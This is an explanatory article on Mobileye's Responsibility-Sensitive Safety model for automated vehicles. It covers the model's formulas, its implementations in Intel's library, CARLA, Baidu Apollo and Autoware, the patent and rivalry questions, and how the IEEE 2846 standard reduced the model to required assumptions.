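# How industry, standards bodies and regulators have used the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model

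## What is RSS, and why did Mobileye want its competitors to use it?

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical rules for safe driving by an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without continuous human control. The rules specify how much room a vehicle must keep around itself, when a situation counts as dangerous, and what the vehicle must then do. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua published the rules in August 2017. All three worked at Mobileye, a Jerusalem company that supplies cameras and chips for driver assistance. Shashua had started the company in 1999 and was its chief executive. The chipmaker Intel bought Mobileye in 2017 for about $15 billion, according to The Register's *Mobileye's autonomous cars are heading to California* (2018).

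Mobileye offered RSS as a definition of safe driving that every manufacturer could meet and every regulator could check, not only as a safety feature for its own cars.

### The trouble with counting miles

Developers of automated vehicles often cited the distance their vehicles had driven as evidence of safety. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) explains why proving safety this way is impractical. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once in every million hours of driving. At an average of 30 miles per hour, an ADS would need to drive 30 million miles to provide evidence that it is merely as safe. The paper predicts that society will demand a thousandfold improvement, which raises the figure to 30 billion miles.

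Even many hours of driving without a failure are weak evidence that a system is safe. "On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proves that a system that fails on average once in N hours has at least a 13% chance of driving N hours without any failure. For rare failures, the exact figure is close to 37%. A flawed system can therefore easily appear flawless. Testing must also start again after any change to the planning software, because the new code may have introduced a fault.

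The alternatives also had defects. A company can keep its "disengagements" (the moments when a human safety driver has to take over) low by testing on quiet roads. A simulator that reproduces traffic accurately around one style of driving may fail around another, because it may not model how people react to a car that behaves oddly. A fixed list of test scenarios encourages developers to tune their software to those scenarios.

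There was also no agreed definition of safe driving to test against. The car industry had a standard, ISO 26262, for hardware failures and software bugs, but a car with neither fault can still pull out in front of a lorry. The only legal standard was the "duty of care", the tort-law requirement to take reasonable care when one's acts could harm others. Courts decide what is reasonable case by case, usually after a crash. Software needs a numerical definition beforehand, and RSS is an attempt to provide one.

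### Five rules and a formula

RSS starts from five rules that most drivers would recognise:

1. Do not hit the vehicle in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, so brake for a car stuck in the junction even if your light is green.
4. Be careful where buildings, parked cars or other traffic hide part of the road.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

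RSS defines these rules mathematically. For any two vehicles, it sets a minimum safe distance along the road and another across it. A situation is *dangerous* when the vehicles are closer than both distances allow. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are always too close lengthwise, but they are not in danger until one drifts too close to the other sideways.

The *proper response* is the set of limits on acceleration and steering that then applies. It depends on which gap became unsafe last. If a car has come too close to the one ahead, it may still accelerate a little during its response time, but must then brake at a set minimum rate until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If two cars have come too close sideways, each must stop moving towards the other. The fifth rule adds an evasive manoeuvre where one is available.

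For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}$$

where

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time;
- $a$ is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time;
- $b_{\min}$ is the least braking the rear car will then apply;
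- $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking the front car may apply.

The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car needs.

For example, suppose one car is following another and both are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during that time, while the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 15.4 metres and reaches 31.5 m/s before it brakes. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 124 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56 metres, so the safe gap is about 83 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, the safe gap falls to about 42 metres. The two-second rule that many human drivers learn would give a gap of 60 metres.

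The proof that this works is by induction. A collision can happen only after the situation has become dangerous, and a car that responds properly from that moment either gets back to a safe distance or stops in time. The same argument applies to every later dangerous moment in the journey. An ADS can treat each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest of the resulting limits, so the calculations need little computing power. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the basic mathematics for the lengthwise direction by formalising RSS in KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems, and proving that no collisions occur.

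### Who chooses the numbers?

Every such proof holds only under its assumptions. If the front car in the example brakes at 9 m/s², the rear car may hit it even while obeying RSS. A designer could guard against this by assuming that the front car could stop instantly, but the safe gap would then grow to 139 metres and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and argue that regulation should set the assumed values.

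The choice is harder when people are hidden from view. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* considers a child who runs out from behind a parked car at 10 km/h and comes into the camera's view only 0.3 metres ahead. To be certain of stopping, a car would have to pass every row of parked cars at less than 1 m/s, slower than walking pace. Mobileye rejected that as too defensive. Under its alternative, the child is at fault rather than the car if the car was travelling at a reasonable speed, did not accelerate once the child appeared, braked, and moved more slowly on average than the child until the collision. Some such limit on the car's responsibility may be unavoidable if cars are to use residential streets, but where to set it depends on how much risk is acceptable, which a proof cannot determine.

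The same paper gives a slightly different account of who should decide the values, leaving them to discussions among industry and standards bodies, "likely facilitated by regulators".

### What the guarantee covers

Mobileye has often put its central claim in absolute terms. Its *Responsibility Sensitive Safety Unwritten Rules of the Road*, for instance, states that a vehicle following the five rules "will never cause an accident". The claim is about driving decisions, and means that an ADS that perceives the road correctly and has working machinery will not choose an action that makes it responsible for a crash.

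RSS does not guarantee that a car will avoid crashes that others cause. A car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it, and the 2017 paper uses this case to show that absolute safety is impossible. Some crashes have no clear culprit under RSS. If the car ahead swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle, the car behind may hit that vehicle without breaking any rule. The paper proves that no collisions would occur if all road users followed RSS, but human drivers will not.

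The proof also does not cover failures of perception, so "On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" returns to statistics for these. It proposes three sensing subsystems built on different technologies, which decide by majority vote whether a situation is dangerous. If each subsystem makes a given kind of safety-critical mistake with probability $p$, the combined system errs with probability at most $6cp^2$, where $c$ measures how far the mistakes are from independent. This would cut the data needed from about a billion hours to about 100,000, provided the subsystems rarely fail together. Fog and heavy snow impair both cameras and lidar (laser ranging), but the paper argues that cameras would tend to miss objects while lidar would tend to report objects that are not there. This argument is plausible but much less secure than the proof about braking.

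Mobileye's often-repeated figure of a thousandfold improvement on human drivers was a design target and a stated belief. Nobody had measured it on the road.

### The campaign

Shashua presented RSS to the public on 17 October 2017, at the World Knowledge Forum in Seoul. He called for standards that "definitively assign accident fault" when human-driven and self-driving vehicles collide, according to the company's announcement, republished by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance as *Intel and Mobileye Offer Formula to Prove Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*. In the same speech, he proposed a software design meant to make self-driving cars cheap enough for mass production, Solomon reported in *Mobileye's CEO sets out formula for safe and cheap self-driving cars*.

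Because of the emphasis on fault, some observers took the speech as an attempt to escape liability, according to Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018). Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, called this a misunderstanding. He wrote that good judgement means avoiding accidents and not merely avoiding blame, and that a green light gives an ADS no right to hit a car that is blocking the junction. The rules support him on that point, since they put duties on the driver who has priority. But the project was always closely tied to liability. Mobileye's paper on pre-crash scenarios calls the moment when danger begins the "blame time", a term that the revised 2017 paper mostly replaces with "danger threshold".

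By May 2018 Mobileye was working with transport regulators to make RSS an industry standard, and Shashua was telling reporters that without such a model autonomous cars would "remain a science project". On 25 October Shalev-Shwartz gave a talk, still listed on Mobileye's RSS page, on formalising the duty of care for self-driving cars. Presenting RSS in terms of "care" tied it to an established legal idea and was more appealing than talking about "blame".

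Mobileye meant the pre-crash paper to show that RSS agrees with common sense. The paper draws on 37 crash scenarios defined by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. These scenarios cover 99.4% of crashes involving light vehicles. For groups of similar scenarios, Mobileye worked out when the situation became dangerous, what each party should have done, and who was therefore responsible. For example, a car that drifts into another lane is at fault because it should have stopped moving sideways.

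The published paper covers less than Shashua suggested in November 2017, when he wrote that all 37 scenarios "fit into the RSS model". It leaves out vehicle failures, loss of control and collisions with stationary objects, because RSS deals with encounters between road users. It also postpones unstructured roads to a later article. The paper compares the model's results with its authors' own judgments and has no independent test of common sense, such as a survey of drivers or a set of court rulings.

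Mobileye concedes that RSS can differ from human judgement when a car without priority pulls out and the driver with priority has room to stop but does not. Under RSS, the second driver can bear all the blame, whereas people would often blame both. Mobileye replies that an ADS will never be blameless under RSS if people would blame it. That reply is convincing if the ADS is the car with priority, but much less so if it is the one pulling out.

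### The case for sharing, and Mobileye's interest in it

By 2019 Intel was describing RSS as an "open, technology-neutral framework", in a fact sheet titled *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS)*. "Technology-neutral" here means that competitors could, in principle, add RSS to planning software of their own design, because RSS is a separate layer that checks the actions the software proposes and rejects any that could lead to danger. Baidu, the Chinese technology company, had already agreed to use RSS, and Intel had published a code library for it. The engineering body IEEE was about to use it as the starting point for a standard, IEEE 2846.

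The public has good reasons to want one definition. Shashua argued that without it companies would compete over who had more sensors or more test miles, which would make cars expensive without showing that they were safe. Another reason is that the formula relies on assumptions about other cars. If one manufacturer assumes that cars ahead never brake harder than 8 m/s² and another builds cars that do, the first manufacturer's proof fails. A company that chose cautious values on its own would also have to sell a car that drove more timidly than its rivals' cars.

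Mobileye also stood to gain. CTech's *Mobileye's Mathematical Approach is the Key to the Autonomous Vehicle Revolution* reported that the company expected RSS to help it launch its own autonomous car. Mobileye had already designed its software around RSS, whereas rivals would have had to adapt theirs to a standard modelled on it. Such a standard would also have made huge test fleets less of an advantage, which matters to a firm that sells camera-based systems for the mass market. These interests don't make Mobileye's public argument wrong, but they gave competitors a reason to be cautious.

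Patents gave them another. In March 2019 Nvidia, a chipmaker that competes with Mobileye, announced a safety model called Safety Force Field, and Shashua accused it of copying RSS. He wrote in *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019), an editorial published by both Mobileye and Intel, that Mobileye had shared all the mathematics because safety "should not be proprietary". The editorial ends by stating that Mobileye "has obtained intellectual property rights" to protect its investment in RSS, but it does not identify those rights.

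Patent records show at least part of what the company was seeking. The three RSS authors are the inventors on *Navigation based on liability constraints* (2021), a US patent that traces back to an application filed on 16 August 2017, the month the paper came out. Its description covers testing a planned manoeuvre against an "accident liability rule" and blocking it if the vehicle could be liable. The claims, which set a patent's legal reach, are narrower. They cover a response, when another vehicle cuts in, that satisfies a majority of the safety constraints drawn from three sensing systems, much like the voting scheme in the 2017 paper. Another application, *Navigation With A Safe Longitudinal Distance* (2021), names all three among its inventors.

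Anyone could therefore read and criticise RSS, but a competitor that built it into a product had to consider whether it needed Mobileye's permission. Neither the 2019 editorial nor Intel's fact sheet offers any licence or a commitment not to enforce the patents.

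## Which companies built RSS into their driving software?

Intel and Mobileye ran RSS in their own test cars. Baidu added it to Apollo, its open-source driving software, and planned to put it into production cars. Two other open-source projects, the CARLA driving simulator and the Autoware driving system, use parts of the model. Apollo and CARLA both relied on a code library that Intel wrote. RSS can brake or steer a simulated car in CARLA, whereas in Apollo it supplied information to planning software that made its own decisions.

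### Intel's open-source library

Intel created the public repository for this library, ad-rss-lib, on 13 February 2019, according to the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms. Jack Weast, an Intel engineer and Mobileye's vice president for automated vehicle standards, presented it in *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety* as a stand-alone library covering "a subset of RSS rules". The library's licence, LGPL-2.1, allows commercial use but contains no express patent grant, so it did not settle whether a competitor needed Mobileye's permission to use RSS.

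Intel's *RSS System Architecture Overview* divides an ADS into parts that sense the road, plan the next move and carry it out. The library runs beside the planner and checks its decisions. The process has five steps, which repeat continuously as the vehicle drives:

1. The vehicle's own software turns sensor data into a list of surrounding objects. It gives each object's position and speed, the limits assumed for its acceleration and braking, and the lanes and priority rules that apply.
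2. The library pairs the vehicle with each object and converts their positions into coordinates for that encounter.
3. It checks each pair lengthwise and sideways, and works out a proper response if the situation is dangerous.
4. It combines the responses into a single set of limits on acceleration, covering lengthwise movement and movement to the left and right.
5. The vehicle's own software applies those limits to the planner's commands.

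For example, suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s, 70 metres behind another car, and the safe gap is 83 metres. A lorry in the lane to its left has just drifted too close. The check on the car ahead requires braking at 4 m/s² or harder once the response time is over, and the check on the lorry limits movement to the left. The library sends both restrictions to the planner, which may choose any action that satisfies them.

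The library must keep a record of earlier moments to choose the right response, so Intel's *FAQ* warns developers not to delete the software objects that hold this record while the system is running.

Developers have to write the code for the first and last steps themselves and classify each encounter before the library checks it. Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization* explains that the library would otherwise force them all to represent roads and maps in the same way. This division of work makes the library easier to fit to different vehicles, but it leaves much of the difficult work to developers. The library can't check the distance to a cyclist the vehicle's sensors miss, and its checks have no effect if the vehicle's controls ignore the limits.

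The user also chooses the assumed values. Weast's slides list maximum braking rates from 8.19 m/s² for a 1996 Honda Civic to 12.57 m/s² for a 2018 Porsche 911 GT3. In the example above, assuming that the car ahead brakes like the Civic gives a safe gap of about 84 metres, while assuming that it brakes like the Porsche gives about 104 metres. Two companies could therefore install the same library and produce cars that keep different distances.

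### The rules that Intel left out

The library covers the first three of the five RSS rules. Intel's architecture document marks the other two, on limited visibility and on avoiding a crash where possible, as "not implemented yet".

Intel extended the library over time. The first releases handled multi-lane roads and junctions where vehicles' paths conflict. Later ones added links to digital maps, then pedestrians and unstructured roads, which have no lanes. But Intel's *C++ Library for Responsibility Sensitive Safety*, the project's main page, still listed hidden road users and evasive manoeuvres as missing when Intel ended the project. The library also assumed that vehicles meeting at a junction always conflict sideways, a cautious assumption that could restrict a car whose path would never have crossed the other vehicle's.

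The missing rules matter most on the residential streets that Mobileye's paper on pre-crash scenarios discussed. A child hidden behind a parked car is not on the list of objects, so the library cannot slow the vehicle until the child comes into view, which may be too late. The library also does not start a swerve to avoid a crash, though it allows the planner to swerve within the limits already in force. A company that wanted all five rules would have had to write these parts itself.

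### How CARLA uses the library

CARLA is an open-source simulator for testing driving software on virtual roads. It supplies the library's inputs and applies its outputs, so researchers can study RSS without writing that code. CARLA's *RSS* describes a component called RssSensor that runs the safety checks. An optional component, RssRestrictor, then changes the throttle, brake and steering commands to follow the proper response.

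RssSensor receives exact information about surrounding traffic and traffic lights from the CARLA simulator, so it does not have to interpret camera images. This makes CARLA a good place to test the driving rules separately from perception.

RssRestrictor's control over the car is less exact. The effect of braking depends on the simulated car's mass and brakes, and the component responds to danger from the side by steering back towards the direction of the lane. According to CARLA's documentation, the car may not achieve the acceleration or braking that RSS requires, but the proof assumes that the rear car brakes at the minimum rate. A collision in CARLA could therefore result from poor control of the car rather than a fault in RSS. The documentation suggests that a real vehicle could adjust its planned path to fit the limits and enforce them with a control loop running more than 1,000 times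 a second.

CARLA includes RSS as an optional feature, which its documentation calls a work in progress. Researchers must build it separately because of a licensing conflict, and it runs only on Linux.

### Baidu's plans and what it built

According to Intel's *Baidu to Integrate Mobileye's Responsibility Sensitive Safety Model Into Apollo Program*, Baidu announced in July 2018 that it would add RSS to the open-source Apollo project, which had 116 partners, and to Apollo Pilot, a commercial version it was developing for several Chinese carmakers. Baidu and Mobileye would also test the model against Chinese driving styles and road conditions, and publish any resulting changes together.

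Baidu announced at the same time that it would use Mobileye's 12-camera vision system in the product it offered to Chinese carmakers. Its support for RSS was therefore part of a wider commercial relationship, which makes it weaker evidence that companies without one would adopt the model.

Apollo Pilot already had a safety model called DPS, and the plan was to add Mobileye's formulas to it. In the same announcement, Intel recommended a stricter design, with a separate layer of fixed rules on top of the planner. Formulas inside DPS could influence a car's decisions without ultimately determining them.

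In January 2019 Baidu demonstrated RSS in Apollo at the CES electronics trade show. Intel (2019) called this the world's first open-source implementation and said it proved RSS useful "with or without Mobileye technology or support". The demonstration supported part of that claim, because Baidu had fitted RSS to its own driving software, but it did not show that RSS made the software safer. Intel created its public repository about five weeks later, so Baidu must have used either an early copy of Intel's library or its own code. Intel's later documentation lists Apollo as a user of the library.

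### Could RSS overrule Apollo's planner?

According to the Intel FAQ, a developer can use ad-rss-lib as an independent safety layer that restricts the vehicle whatever the planner decides. The developer can also feed the library's results back to the planner, or use them inside the planner to compare possible manoeuvres. In Apollo, the library is inside the planning module "to provide additional information".

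Apollo's code fits that description. In one published configuration for lane following, the software chooses a path and calculates speeds before it runs the RSS task. The planner's output format has a separate section for the RSS results, which records whether the situation is safe, the current and required distances to the vehicle ahead, and the range of acceleration that RSS allows. The planned path and speeds are in another part of the same message, which goes to the software that controls the vehicle.

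The order of the tasks and Intel's description both suggest that RSS assessed the planner's decisions but did not overrule them, whereas Mobileye had proposed giving RSS a veto. Another part of Apollo could in principle read the RSS limits and enforce them.

It is harder to establish whether current versions of Apollo still contain the RSS code. Apollo's *Release 11.0*, which collects the project's release notes, does not mention RSS in any entry from version 3.0 to version 11.0. But Apollo gained its RSS code during that period, so the notes evidently omit some features, and the absence of RSS from them is not evidence that Baidu removed the code.

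Baidu's notes for the later Apollo 10.0 describe a safety system that can intervene in the driving, but they do not connect it to RSS. They refer to ISO 26262 and to ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that can arise even when nothing has broken. Apollo 10.0 monitors its sensors, computers and software for faults, and has independent functions for detecting collisions and traffic violations. The safety system can respond with a warning, gentle braking or emergency braking, and begins to do so in less than a millisecond.

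The evidence for commercial use is weaker still. The July 2018 announcement documents only Baidu's intention to deploy RSS commercially. Intel's January 2019 announcement reported the open-source implementation but did not mention Apollo Pilot. The presence of RSS in open-source Apollo does not show that any carmaker sold it to customers. The Apollo notes for versions 6.0 to 9.0 describe the included models and methods as for research only and discourage commercial use. Version 11.0 is intended for working vehicles such as delivery vehicles, street sweepers and campus shuttles, but its notes do not link these vehicles to RSS.

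### The end of Intel's support

Intel has since stopped maintaining ad-rss-lib and will no longer fix bugs, publish updates or accept patches. According to a notice on a mirror of the project's GitHub page, the owner archived the repository on 7 August 2025, making it read-only. That date is consistent with data from Ecosyste.ms, which show that the repository was still active on 25 February 2025, when developers changed it.

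By then, GitHub users had made 138 linked copies (forks) of the repository, and 342 had starred it. These figures show some interest from developers but not how many used the code in a vehicle. In its notice, Intel invites anyone who still needs the library to continue developing it independently, which the open-source licence permits. A company that relies on the code for safety must now find and fix faults in it without Intel's help. The two rules will remain missing unless someone else adds them.

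Developers can also use the RSS formula without Intel's library, since it takes only a few lines of code. The Autoware Foundation, which oversees the open-source Autoware driving system, documents a module that uses RSS to calculate how far to stay behind other vehicles. The module adjusts speed smoothly to keep that distance, including when another car enters or leaves the lane. It uses the safe distance as a target for ordinary driving, whereas in Mobileye's model a situation becomes dangerous once the gap is shorter than that distance.

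The Autoware module also goes beyond RSS in at least one situation. If a stopped vehicle is blocking a neighbouring lane, the module can hold the car back to let another driver move into its lane. RSS would not require this while the other driver was still at a safe distance. The RSS formula is therefore one component of Autoware's driving behaviour, and using it does not mean that Autoware applies the whole model.

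### Valeo and Nvidia

Valeo, a French car-parts supplier, publicly supported RSS in January 2019. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Valeo, Mobileye enter partnership for autonomous vehicle safety standard* reported that Valeo and Mobileye would develop and promote a standard based on RSS in China, Europe and the United States. According to Intel, Valeo would help draft methods for verifying automated vehicles, fund public research on RSS and take part in standards committees.

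Intel presented the agreement under the heading "How Valeo is Adopting RSS", but the terms did not commit Valeo to putting the model in a product, so the agreement is not evidence that Valeo built RSS into driving software. Valeo was supporting a proposed standard, and its work would have an effect mainly through the committees that write such standards.

Nvidia promoted its own safety model, Safety Force Field. Shashua's accusation that Nvidia copied RSS came from a direct competitor, so it needs independent support. Some similarity was likely even without copying, because any model for preventing rear-end collisions has to compare two vehicles' stopping distances.

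Whether or not the accusation was fair, Nvidia's model set back Mobileye's campaign for a single shared definition, because the industry now had a second model under a different name. Even if the ideas were the same, carmakers using different models might not choose the same assumptions.

### Mobileye's own vehicles

Mobileye designed its own software around RSS and also used the model on public roads. Intel stated in its fact sheet that a fleet of development vehicles had demonstrated the "real-world effectiveness" of RSS on the busy streets of Jerusalem. Weast also said that the company used RSS in its own fleet in "very challenging environments".

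Driving in Jerusalem was a reasonable test of whether RSS was too cautious for practical use, because a car that kept excessive gaps would struggle to make progress in heavy city traffic. It was a much weaker test of safety, because demonstrating safety by counting miles takes an impractical number of miles, as explained in the 2017 paper.

Mobileye also planned to use RSS in passenger services with partners. In January 2019 Intel announced that the model would help keep vehicles safe in two planned fleets, one in Israel with Volkswagen and Champion Motors and the other with Beijing Public Transport. Mobileye was a partner in both projects, so launching them would not have shown that a competitor had chosen RSS for its own system.

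Mobileye continued to promote RSS for others to use. Its article *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS* (2023) called RSS an "open, comprehensive, and verifiable" model that the company had shared with the world. It also put a trademark symbol after the name. RSS had become a Mobileye brand as well as a proposal for the whole industry, which gave competitors another reason to prefer a standard with a neutral name.

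## Did RSS become a technical standard?

RSS has not become an IEEE or ISO standard. In 2019 IEEE began a project to write a formal model of safe driving, with RSS as the starting point. The result, IEEE 2846, came out in April 2022 and is much narrower. It sets out a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider. A company can meet the standard with RSS, a competitor's model or one of its own. In China, an industry alliance published a voluntary standard that, according to Mobileye, is based on RSS. ISO turned an industry white paper that features RSS into a technical report in 2020, but replaced that report in 2025.

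### From a formal model to a set of assumptions

Intel's Jack Weast chaired the IEEE group. According to *IEEE to Define a Formal Model for Safe Automated Vehicle Decision-Making*, an Intel announcement republished by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, the standard would establish "a formal rules-based mathematical model" that anyone could apply and local governments could adjust. It would also include a test method and tools for checking whether a vehicle conformed. IEEE expected to publish a first version within a year. Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS* suggested that the standard might vindicate RSS in Mobileye's dispute with Nvidia over Safety Force Field.

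The group first met on 30 January 2020, at Intel's campus in San Jose. The agenda published by IEEE (2020) listed presentations on three models: RSS, Nvidia's Safety Force Field, and Rulebook, a method from the self-driving software company nuTonomy that ranks driving rules by priority. Nvidia, Intel, Arm, Baidu, Infineon, NXP, Qualcomm, the consultancy Exponent and National Taiwan University committed to the group that day. Waymo, Google's sister company, was undecided, according to the minutes from IEEE (2020). The group asked five people, from Intel, Uber, Waymo and two smaller companies, to narrow the project's scope.

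By the middle of the year the project had a new title and a new purpose.

| Date | Title | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A Formal Model for Safety Considerations in Automated Vehicle Decision Making | A mathematical model of safe driving, with a test method and tools |
| Mid-2020 | Assumptions for Models in Safety-Related Automated Vehicle Behavior | A minimum set of assumptions, methods of verification and one example model |
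| April 2022 | Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems | A required minimum set of assumptions, with informative material on models and verification |

Waymo did join the group, and its Qi Hommes became vice chair while Uber's Kevin Gay became secretary, according to IEEE's *March–June 2020 Status Report*. Aurora, AMD, Nuro, Rivian and the US standards agency NIST joined later in 2020. When the standard was published, the group had about 30 members with one vote each, including Ford and Zoox, according to Weast in Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*.

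### Why the group dropped the formal model

The clearest reason is in the minutes of the first meeting, where an unnamed participant proposed that the group seek agreement on assumptions "outside the context of any specific formal model", because nearly all formal models need them. For example, any model that compares stopping distances needs a figure for how hard the car ahead may brake. Companies could agree on which quantities every model has to bound, even if they would never agree on a model.

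Weast soon argued for the same approach. In *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance* (July 2020), he asked what measures of safe driving measure, and answered "Assumptions!" He had already seen how much depended on them. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined how RSS copes with differences in vehicles, road geometry and the environment. They concluded that allowing for the worst case could greatly restrict what a car may do, and that safety could not be guaranteed in some situations. Philip Koopman, the lead author, was one of the five people who later narrowed the IEEE project.

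Weast gave another reason in the Fierce Electronics interview. He said the group had to abandon the idea of perfect safety because a perfectly safe car could drive no faster than 5 mph. This explains why the standard is based on what is foreseeable rather than what is possible, but not why the group gave up on a single model, since RSS already relied on assumptions about what is foreseeable.

None of these accounts mentions commercial rivalry, but it may well have played a part, since Intel had one vote in a group that included Nvidia, whose own model was under consideration. Patents were also an issue from the first meeting, where Intel declared patents and pending patents on RSS and Nvidia declared pending patents on Safety Force Field. Both promised IEEE a letter of assurance, in which a patent holder states whether, and on what terms, it will license patents essential to a standard.

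This was more concrete than Mobileye's earlier statements about openness, but it became less valuable for RSS when the scope changed. A company can conform to IEEE 2846 without using RSS, so RSS patents may not be essential to the standard, and a promise limited to essential patents may not cover them.

### What IEEE 2846 requires

The standard's central term is *reasonably foreseeable*, which it defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". A *safety-related model* represents the safety-relevant aspects of driving behaviour, using assumptions about what is reasonably foreseeable. It can be a set of equations like RSS, a list of rules, a motion planner or a separate program that checks a planner's decisions.

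IEEE (2022) explained the near-final draft in a presentation that January. The group chose and described a set of common driving situations, then identified which properties of other road users' movement, such as speed, braking and direction, mattered in each. It then decided which of these were relevant to safety for each type of road user, and wrote an assumption for each.

The simplest scenario has the automated vehicle following another road user, with nobody behind it and enough room to avoid a collision without an emergency manoeuvre. It comes with one assumption:

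$$\beta_{\text{lon}}(t)\le\beta^{\max}_{\text{lon}}$$

Here $\beta_{\text{lon}}(t)$ is how hard the road user ahead is braking at time $t$, and $\beta^{\max}_{\text{lon}}$, written $b_{\max}$ in the RSS formula, is the hardest braking that is reasonably foreseeable. A developer's model must take this limit into account, whether the road user ahead is a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian.

If another road user is following the automated vehicle, the model must also consider how fast that follower might accelerate, how weakly it might brake and how long it might take to respond. These are the other three assumed values in the RSS formula, applied here to the follower instead of the automated vehicle. Other models of rear-end collisions need these quantities too, so the overlap is not strong evidence that the group copied RSS.

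Other scenarios cover driving alongside another road user, meeting oncoming traffic, encountering pedestrians crossing the road, and negotiating junctions. For a crossing pedestrian, who may be ignoring a red signal, the sample assumptions limit walking speed, turning rate and response time. One junction scenario covers road users hidden behind buildings, hills or other vehicles, which Intel's RSS library never addressed.

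### What the standard leaves open

IEEE 2846 lists the limits that a model must include but does not set their values. Two companies can both conform to the standard while assuming different braking rates for the car ahead. As the Honda and Porsche figures showed, that choice alone can change the safe gap by about 20 metres.

A companion white paper shows how hard it would be to agree on values. The group reviewed 30 technical documents on how road users move. One gave an average pedestrian speed of 1.5 m/s at a crosswalk without signals, another a maximum of 4.6 m/s for a person crossing illegally, and others a running maximum of 12.4 m/s, close to the top speed of the best sprinters. At those speeds, a pedestrian would cover about 3, 9 and 25 metres in two seconds. A car that assumed the highest speed for every pedestrian on the pavement would hardly move in a city, but it would be unprepared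 for anyone in a hurry if it assumed only the average.

*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard mentions that regulators or manufacturers need to refine the assumptions. The standard also leaves open how the assumptions should vary with an ADS's operational design domain, the roads, speeds and weather its developer designed it for.

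The standard also does not prescribe how the automated vehicle must behave. RSS combines assumptions about other road users with a proper response for the vehicle itself, but IEEE 2846 makes only the assumptions compulsory. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out that the standard contains no procedure for assessing conformity and does not guarantee that conforming vehicles are safe around one another. Without shared parameter values, one manufacturer's safety proof can fail because another's cars brake harder than it assumed.

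The official scope on IEEE's working-group page excludes perception and prediction errors, and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system in all scenarios. The January 2022 presentation went further, claiming that "Only IEEE 2846 provides a framework for acceptable risk". That claim is hard to accept because the standard contains no values and no pass or fail criteria. The standard is more useful as a checklist for assessors, who can ask a company what it assumed about each limit and why.

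### Where RSS appears

The mandatory parts of IEEE 2846 do not require RSS. The influence of RSS is easiest to see in the informative part, which lists attributes that the working group found in the models its members contributed. IEEE's *July–December 2020 Status Report* names RSS, Safety Force Field and Rulebooks among those models. Several attributes closely resemble RSS, including that a model "defines a hazardous situation" and "defines proper responses". Others, such as obeying the laws of physics, could describe almost any serious model.

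Safety Force Field has a similar aim to RSS. In *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field*, Nistér, Lee and colleagues (2019) write that no vehicle can guarantee safety regardless of what others do, but that it can guarantee not to contribute to an unsafe situation. They add that no collisions would occur if every road user had such a guarantee. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had made much the same argument for RSS two years earlier, which helps explain why the group could extract common attributes from the two models.

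The informative part also suggests seven ways to verify that a model considers the required assumptions, from formal proof to tests on public roads. In one example, a monitor checks the planner's proposed path against the assumptions, an arrangement much like the one Intel recommended for RSS. Developers can also use methods that are not on the list.

In February 2023 the group published a second white paper, *Example Applications of IEEE Std 2846-2022 to Formal Safety-Related Models*, which imposes no requirements. It applies the standard's assumptions to three models, according to a status report from IEEE (2024). The group had planned the paper as an analysis of the contributed models, so RSS, Safety Force Field and Rulebooks are likely candidates.

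A separate proposal used the RSS formulas more directly. In the slides from July 2020, Weast presented metrics from Arizona's Institute of Automated Mobility, while SAE International, another engineering standards body, was planning its own document on the subject. One metric divides a car's actual distance from another road user by the minimum distance under RSS. If the minimum is 83 metres, a car 70 metres behind another scores 0.84. A second metric counts how often the automated vehicle itself makes both the lengthwise and sideways gaps too small. A regulator could use these metrics to assess a car whose software does not use RSS, but someone would still have to choose the assumed values.

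### The follow-up documents

Weast stepped down as chair in 2022 after taking a new position at Intel, and Waymo's Francesca Favaro became acting chair. IEEE's *June 2022 Status Report* (2022) lists ideas members submitted for further work. One was how an ADS should respond to other road users, including where visibility is poor. That work would have brought the group closer to the full RSS model, but the two projects that went ahead in 2023 were about assumptions.

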